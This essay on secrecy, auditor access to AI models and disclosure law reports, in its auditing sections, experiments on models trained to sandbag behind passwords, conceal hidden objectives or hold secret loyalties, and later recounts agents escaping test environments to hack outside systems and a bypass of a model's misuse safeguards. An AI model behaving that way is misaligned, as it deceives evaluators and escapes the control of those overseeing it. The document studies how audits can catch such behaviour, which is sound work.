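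Anyone can now read ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025), which describes the four original ciphers. Academic cryptographers have begun to study them, and *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that TEA4 also has a reduced key, of 56 bits. The February 2023 edition of ETSI's rules for TEA1, issued a year after ETSI first met the researchers, did not mention the shortened key. The July 2025 edition gives the effective length of 32 bits in one sentence.

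### The same problem in 2025

ETSI had advised users of TEA1 to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the recipient's radio can remove. The Critical Communications Association (TCCA), an industry group, had designed a widely used version and also distributed it under NDA. Midnight Blue extracted the version used in a Sepura radio and reported six more problems in August 2025. One variant reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). Midnight Blue also found that ETSI's fix for one of the vulnerabilities announced in 2023 did not work.

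Murgatroyd replied that suppliers and customers choose the key length together, and that government users would probably know what they had bought. According to Zetter (2025) in *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, Wetzels doubted that non-Western governments would knowingly spend millions on 56-bit security. He said some manufacturers mentioned the shorter key in brochures and others did not mention it at all. The researchers could not check Murgatroyd's claim that TCCA's design left the key length open, because they did not have the confidential documents.

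### How far Kerckhoffs's principle applies

Meijer and colleagues appeal to a rule that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 article on military cryptography. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner of a stolen key can choose another in moments, but replacing a cipher in millions of radios takes years, and with so many radios in circulation somebody will eventually extract the cipher from one.

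A cipher can satisfy the principle even if its design is secret, as TEA2 apparently did. Publishing the design is mainly a way to find out whether it does. TEA1 failed because anyone who knew its design could break it.

A fair objection is that Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about ciphers, not about every technical secret. A Format Book has no key to change after a leak, and neither do instructions for making a biological weapon, so an AI developer could not make its model's dangerous knowledge harmless once it leaked. The principle gives no reason to publish such information. It applies more naturally to a model's safeguards, because a filter that works only while attackers don't understand it will fail once they do.

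The harm from TETRA's NDAs did not depend on the principle, however. To protect themselves, radio buyers needed to know only that TEA1's key was effectively 32 bits long, and ETSI could have told them that while keeping the rest of the design confidential. In the 2023 interview, Zetter suggested that independent researchers could study the secret ciphers, give ETSI time to fix any problems, and then publish their findings without revealing the ciphers. Murgatroyd said that this "would have been a great idea".

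## 2023 to 2026: What AI developers stopped publishing, and what auditors miss without it

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page paper, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which covers the model's exam results in detail. The report says that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for a language model. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in public and licensed text, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. The report gives no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

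OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune in an interview that competition was the main reason for publishing less at the time (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm.

A model that has already seen an exam's questions may score well from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions during training, so it scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower score. It also found that parts of a well-known set of test tasks had accidentally entered the training data, and dropped that test. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders could no longer confirm that OpenAI had caught every overlap, because doing so required the training data.

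OpenAI also wrote that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. So OpenAI already treated disclosure to outsiders it chose as separate from publication.

### How much developers publish

Since October 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The third edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025).

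| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the 2025 edition kept only nine unchanged. It adapted 36, making several stricter, and the other 55 were new. Companies also tend to score higher when they fill in their own reports, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit one fell from 74% to 30%.

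However, some developers did publish less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025, although it had the third-highest score that year. Rankings also changed, and new questions affect rankings less than scores because every company is scored on the same ones. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

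Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average they met 15% of the indicators for its size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, compared with 25% for how people use the models and 26% for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most three of the 34 indicators for the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. No company published how much its training data overlapped with its tests, information that would have settled any doubts about GPT-4's exam results.

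The developers also published more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, but none published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests.

IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly all of this and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost only about $10 million to build, and the company sells to businesses that want reassurance about what they are buying. A company with one of the most capable models would give away more by publishing its methods.

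An auditor can manage without some of the missing items, such as how much water a training run used or how a company organises its staff. Overlap between training data and tests matters much more because it affects how much a test result means. The index also measures only what companies tell the public, so a low score does not show that auditors lacked access. An auditor may learn more under an NDA, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* observes that developers increasingly share information privately.

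### Whether the reasons for secrecy apply to auditors

If a developer publishes a training method, a rival could copy it without paying for the research behind it. That is a strong reason not to publish, but a much weaker reason to withhold the method from an auditor who signs an NDA and does not build models. DVD manufacturers had to send their products to laboratories that mostly belonged to competitors, although those products could already be on sale, so competitors would learn less from them than from a training method.

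Some risk remains, because auditors may work for several developers in turn and their staff may later join one of them. A developer can reduce it by letting auditors use information without taking it away. For example, an auditor could measure the overlap between a test and the training data on the developer's computers and leave with only a single number.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also keep quiet for legal reasons. Copyright holders are suing several of them over training data, and evidence about a model's risks could help people it has harmed to sue. An NDA does not fully remove this worry. The contract terms OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, allow assessors to disclose information if a court orders it. But this reason is about shielding the company from the consequences of its own actions, so it deserves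 less weight than the others when the question is whether a model is safe.

Preventing misuse is a better reason to withhold information. A list of the pathogen questions a model answers best would help someone who wanted to make a weapon, so a developer should not publish it. But an auditor testing for that danger needs this information. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards, so they could see what the model could do when it did not refuse.

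Sutskever's argument about future models concerned how developers make them. A careless company or a hostile state with a detailed account of the training might build an equally capable model. This is a reason not to publish the account, but a small auditing organisation that reads it still lacks the computing power to build such a model.

Developers also worry about the theft of weights, since a thief would have the model itself and could remove its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes a way to give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy. The auditor sends programs to the developer's computers, which run them on the model and return the results. The paper calls this "de facto white-box" access, and the only limitation it lists compared with full white-box access is that the auditor cannot copy the weights. It also suggests having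 auditors work in secure rooms. Each extra person with access still gives an attacker another possible target. Contextual access, such as reading training records or interviewing staff, does not expose the weights, so the fear of theft is no reason to refuse it.

Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index publish the measures they use to protect their weights. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies could say that describing their security would help attackers, but a general description evidently does little harm, and an auditor can look at the details in private.

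None of these reasons justifies refusing a vetted auditor outright, though several justify controls on what the auditor can copy or repeat. But giving information to auditors does not replace publishing it. Readers of an audit must trust the auditor, much as buyers of a DVD player had to trust the logo. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosures alone cannot create the trust that public transparency can.

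### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models involved little more than sending questions and reading answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which appeared that month, gives several reasons why this is not enough.

A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. To find an input that makes the model give dangerous instructions, the auditor starts with any request, calculates which changes make a dangerous answer more likely, makes them and repeats. An auditor without the weights has to find such an input by trial and error.

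With black-box access, auditors also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before the model received it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief would get the model without the filter.

Third, a developer who knows what the auditor will ask can train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying fault. Contextual access can reveal this and help an auditor trace a fault to the data that caused it.

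In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI law, that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* called this claim unsubstantiated. But the paper's own case rested mainly on reasoning and on studies of particular techniques, and it did not report a trial in which auditors with different levels of access examined the same model. Three of its authors also worked at Apollo Research, which assesses models for developers and would benefit from deeper access.

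### A hidden objective and a secret loyalty

The following year Marks and colleagues ran such a trial. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever scores well in training even if the developer would not want it. Four teams of researchers then examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

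Supporters of deeper access would predict this result, but it is weak evidence by itself. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among the four teams had a one-in-four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear from the result alone which they needed. This matters for the comparison with DVD because the training data is the closer counterpart to a Format Book.

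*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested a different kind of help, giving auditors prior information. The researchers trained models of several sizes to secretly serve the interests of a particular "principal", then audited them with black-box methods at four levels of prior information. At the first three levels, the auditors did not know whom the model served, and none of the methods detected the loyalty. Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by holding long conversations with it and looking for bad behaviour, gave the altered models about the same scores as ordinary ones.

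At the fourth level, where the auditors knew the principal's identity, one of the simpler methods exposed the loyalty in 0% to 13% of 30 attempts, depending on the model. Petri drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of 20 conversations with each altered model. But an unaltered version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so an auditor who did not already know which model had been altered could easily have flagged the wrong one.

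Knowing what to look for therefore helped more than asking more questions. In a real audit, contextual access might provide that knowledge. For instance, an auditor who found thousands of flattering conversations about one politician in the training data could focus on how the model treated that politician. The experiment did not test whether auditors would notice such a pattern, because nobody in it saw the training data.

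### A search for models that hide their abilities

The most informative experiment on developers' claims that a model has no dangerous ability is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

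In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and record their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5. It missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

Questions alone failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The harmless models also had odd habits that looked like signs of deception.

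The models' internal activity gave the blue team a better clue, but the team did not trust it. The team used probes, simple programs trained to distinguish the internal activity of a model told to be honest from that of a model told to be dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for dishonesty on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as one model's habit of using double negatives, and the team had no clean way to remove these false alarms. White-box access had provided evidence against Cedar, but the team could not interpret it reliably and reached the wrong verdict.

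The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. The blue team repeatedly trained each suspected model on a stronger model's correct solution to one test question and measured how much its score changed. Cedar improved so much across several tests that the team correctly concluded it had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, and the team still wrongly believed that model was sandbagging. The team finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

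Oak shows that time can matter as much as access. It underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time to set up fine-tuning for that kind of task. The team had rightly suspected Oak in the first phase but then cleared it. After the game, the researchers found that fine-tuning on a single example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, which they believe would have persuaded the team that Oak was underperforming. An auditor with full access but only a few days to use it could make the same mistake.

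The blue team did not know how the red team had trained the models. Accurate training records would have contained examples of failing without the password, and so would almost certainly have exposed Cedar and Oak. But Taylor and colleagues write that their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and such a developer could falsify the records. Contextual access works best when a developer has made a mistake or overlooked something. If the developer is lying, the auditor needs evidence from the model itself.

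OpenAI gave several organisations access to GPT-5's chain of thought because sandbagging might be visible only there. Such access would not have helped the blue team, because the red team had directly trained the models to underperform without writing any reasoning about it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of what a model is doing.

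### When looking inside helped less

Sheshadri and colleagues compared access on a larger scale, using an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit many times. They planted hidden behaviours in an open model from Meta. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

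The auditing agent could always chat with the model, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each model in each set-up, or 896 attempts per set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there. Another made the model write the user's next message, and the third gave it plain text to complete with no chat format. These tools helped only when a second AI model generated a wide variety of prompts for them, and not when the agent wrote its own.

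White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. With one tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, overall success fell to 22.3% because the altered models produced false confessions and the agent wasted time on them.

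In one case the model behaved normally with most people but gave only praise to anyone from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

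These results partly support Google's view that checking inputs and outputs can work better than looking inside. But the best tools went beyond a normal chat window, so the results do not show that auditors need only what an ordinary customer gets. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use what its tools found. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, one white-box tool pointed to features of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same access.

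The agent also could not fine-tune the models and never saw any training data, the two kinds of access that seem most promising for other reasons. Fine-tuning was the blue team's most effective method for detecting sandbagging. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that current tools for reading internal activity add little to a well-designed black-box audit, but it is not evidence against contextual access.

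Black-box tools are not always better, either. Making the model write the user's messages was one of the best methods in AuditBench, but it failed against the sandbagging models, where probes did better. Which method works depends on the fault, and an auditor does not know the fault in advance.

### What a planted flaw can show

Researchers plant flaws so that they know what an audit should find. If auditors examine a real model and find nothing, nobody can tell whether they missed something. Experiments with planted flaws prove that a black-box audit can miss a serious fault, but they cannot show how often this happens with real models.

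A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short, narrow round of training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internal activity, whereas a fault that emerged gradually over months might be spread more widely. Their agent was also told that each model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. A real auditor has to consider that nothing may be wrong, and could not list ten possible faults and claim success if one was right.

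The red team's sandbagging may also be harder to find than real sandbagging, because the red team built its models to defeat the blue team, while most developers do not set out to deceive their auditors. A model that decided for itself to do badly might reveal this in its written reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may recover abilities more easily from a password-locked model than from one with its own motive to hide them. They had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team, so their numbers are not estimates of how often each method works.

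An AI system can have flaws outside its model's weights. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) put faults in the software between medical prediction models and the auditor, GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who inspected only the weights would miss these faults. AI companies also surround their models with filters and instructions, so auditors with white-box access to a model still need to test the product that customers use.

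### Which claims need which access

The minimum access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. In the table below, a level of access is enough if it could plausibly produce evidence against a false claim. It does not have to prove that a claim is true, which none of these methods can do.

Some rows are supported only by argument. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors deal with models that recognise tests by training a probe to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it is being tested or in real use. If the probe consistently does better than chance, that information is available to the model, whatever its answers look like. The model might still behave the same way in both situations, so this result would justify further checks but would not prove deception.

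The rows on contextual access also lack experimental support, because none of these experiments isolated the effect of giving auditors training data or internal records. So the experiments do not directly settle whether auditors need the AI equivalent of a Format Book. For some claims, the argument that they do is close to conclusive even without experiments. For example, an auditor cannot measure how much a test overlaps with the training data without a way to search that data.

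| Safety claim | Least access that can test it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no conspicuous bad habit, such as flattering every user | Black-box | Experiment: Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably found flattery by chatting |
| The model has no hidden objective or behaviour | Black-box for some; weights and training data may be necessary for others | Experiment, with mixed results |
| The model is not secretly loyal to someone | Black-box if the auditor already suspects whom it serves; otherwise probably contextual | Experiment for the first part, argument for the second |
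| The model does not hide its abilities in tests | White-box, including fine-tuning | Experiment: Taylor and colleagues' blue team caught one of two models, with false alarms |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability even without its safeguards | Black-box access to a version without safeguards | Argument |
| The model itself refuses dangerous requests, without relying on a filter | Separate access to the model and the filter | Argument |
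| The model cannot tell tests from real use | White-box | Argument |
| Good test results do not come from having seen the questions in training | Contextual: a way to search the training data | Argument |
| The developer published all the relevant test results, including the bad ones | Contextual: internal records and staff | Argument |

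## 2024 to 2026: What regulators can demand to see

Auditors need training data or internal records to check some safety claims, and a developer can refuse to share them unless a law or contract requires it. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that force developers to disclose technical details. The most sensitive details go only to a government body. Independent auditors get much less information than government bodies under these laws, and the public mostly gets summaries.

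### What the European Commission can see

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose AI models", such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model has to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the training method, the reasons for the main design choices, the sources of the training data and how the developer filtered it, and the computing power used. OpenAI left most of this out of its GPT-4 report.

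Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models also have to document how they tested them and what they found.

Developers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they do not have to publish it. Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), also lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to check compliance. This could include incident records and unpublished test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide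 annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 92 lets the Commission examine the model itself if documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts. The Act mentions access through a programming interface or to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while using it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access.

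The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the evaluators' questions and training the model to answer them.

Independent experts can carry out these evaluations for the Commission. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. Most of the DVD verification laboratories belonged to companies that sold DVD products, so they would have struggled to meet these criteria. The rules also give the Commission a firm legal basis for using outside experts, which it lacked when it appointed its trustee in the Microsoft case.

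Article 78 of the Act requires the experts to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential, and requires authorities to request only data they strictly need. An expert who found a serious fault could therefore report it to the Commission but could not publish the confidential evidence. DVD laboratories worked under similar secrecy, but the Commission has stronger remedies than Toshiba did. It can restrict a model's sale or order its recall, while Toshiba's main sanction for a product that failed verification was to withdraw the logo.

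### How the Commission has used its powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act, but not the powers over general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission's online text of *Article 92* marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in that article.

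The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The questions covered copyright as well as safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reported that the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, what access they offer to external evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The answers could show the Commission which developers give auditors little access, but they don't give the auditors any more access.

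Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to more specific requests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report.

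In November the Commission confirmed the requests in its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. An outside auditor could not have compiled a full list of breaches, because outsiders usually learn only of the incidents that a company discloses or a victim notices.

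The Commission may not have a right to all of this, and the courts have not settled the question. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to demand records from the period when a developer decides whether a model is safe to release. But the exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to mitigate risks throughout a model's life.

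By the end of November 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine for a developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Office calls informal dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. So its right to employee-level access looks strong in law, but nobody yet knows how it will work against a developer that resists.

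### What the Code of Practice gives independent evaluators

The AI Act gives auditors a right of access only if the Commission appoints them. The closest thing to a right for other auditors is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out one way for developers of models with systemic risk to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can try to show that it complies in another way.

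The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office says most of the relevant developers have signed.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 entitle these evaluators to "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get relevant training data and past test results. They should have enough time too, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. This is sensible, since the blue team in the sandbagging experiment ran out of time.

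This goes well beyond black-box access, but a developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early but could not appoint qualified ones, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" also leave the developer a lot of discretion until the AI Office disagrees.

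After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" most naturally means free of charge, since developers normally charge for access through a programming interface. The appendices on testing before release do not use the word, but they require developers to provide an adequate computing budget, which would be hard to reconcile with charging evaluators for the computing they use. By contrast, even people who only wanted to read a DVD Format Book had to pay.

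The Code also allows more publication than the DVD licence did. A developer must let post-release evaluators publish their findings within 30 business days of learning about them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the risk materially worse. It must not retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators who follow the rules, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit on delays for evaluators who test a model before release. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need to access, so their freedom to publish depends more on their contracts.

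Developers still choose the evaluators. They have to publish their selection criteria, but the Code gives researchers no right to appeal if every developer turns them down. DVD was more open in this respect, because any manufacturer that paid the fee and signed the agreement could get the books.

The AI Office is trying to make the choice of evaluators less arbitrary. In July 2026 it proposed scoring them on their qualifications and their independence from developers, as described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also called a workshop for January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises two questions that the Commission has not yet settled: on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether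 the report should say if the missing material affects its conclusions.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model before release. It describes the training method and data in general terms, the test results, and how much access external evaluators had. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use these examples to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly run test. The public gets only summaries of these reports, and only when necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

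Under the Act itself, developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks most of them to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. The list could help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its website, but an auditor could not use it to measure how much the training data overlaps with a particular test.

### What California and New York require

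In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents explaining how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. One such law, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

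A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using outside assessors, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it has to summarise its assessment of these risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require it to involve any, so a developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

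Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so auditors and journalists can't get them that way.

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, but no outsider has to approve a redaction in advance, and a developer could plausibly call most of the details in Annex XI trade secrets.

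New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, including in its rules on redaction. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like SB 53, the law relies mainly on disclosure and does not give independent auditors a right to enter a company or inspect a model.

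| Rules | What the authority can see | What an independent auditor can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and the model itself | Nothing by right, unless the Commission appoints the auditor | A summary of the training data |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed report on each model | The model and relevant information, if a signatory selects the auditor | Summaries, when necessary |
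| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same as the public | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports | The same as the public | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |

Some legislators want to add an audit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, endorsed an Illinois bill that would build on both laws with audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. The audits would not assess whether those policies are any good, but at present outsiders often cannot tell even whether companies follow them.

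### Proposals for a federal law

The United States has no comparable federal law. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute does, but both rely on developers' cooperation. The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the limits of relying on cooperation. The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a way around all of the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, argued that companies should no longer make such decisions alone.

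The fix may well have worked, but the institute had no power to insist on testing the product that customers would actually use. The European Commission could demand such a test under Article 92.

Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether a federal law should override state laws. In April 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte said he was close to releasing a comprehensive bill that would do so. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it because he thought it lacked critical safety requirements. Senator Marsha Blackburn was preparing to advance her own bill.

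On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

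The lack of a licence is not necessarily a fault, since strict licensing could leave very few organisations able to do the work. But if developers can also choose their evaluators, they may pick lenient ones, as DVD manufacturers could with their laboratories. The EU's plan to score evaluators is one way to reduce this risk without banning anyone. The high threshold for blocking a model is a more serious weakness, because an auditor's doubts about a safety claim will rarely amount to proof of imminent catastrophe.

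### Technical standards that people have to buy

The EU's harmonised standards are another kind of closed document, and they resemble a Format Book more closely than a developer's training records do. Many EU laws state safety requirements in general terms and leave the details to these standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request and national standards bodies sell. The AI Act uses the same system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk AI systems, and a system that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

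In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered a test for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both decisions in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*.

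The court reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because of its legal effects. Manufacturers do not usually have to follow one, but the presumption of conformity gives them a strong reason to, and proving compliance another way can be difficult and expensive. The rule of law requires that people can find out what the law is, and they may also need the standard to check whether a product complies. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, which outweighed the standards bodies' interest in selling copies. It did not decide whether copyright protected the standards.

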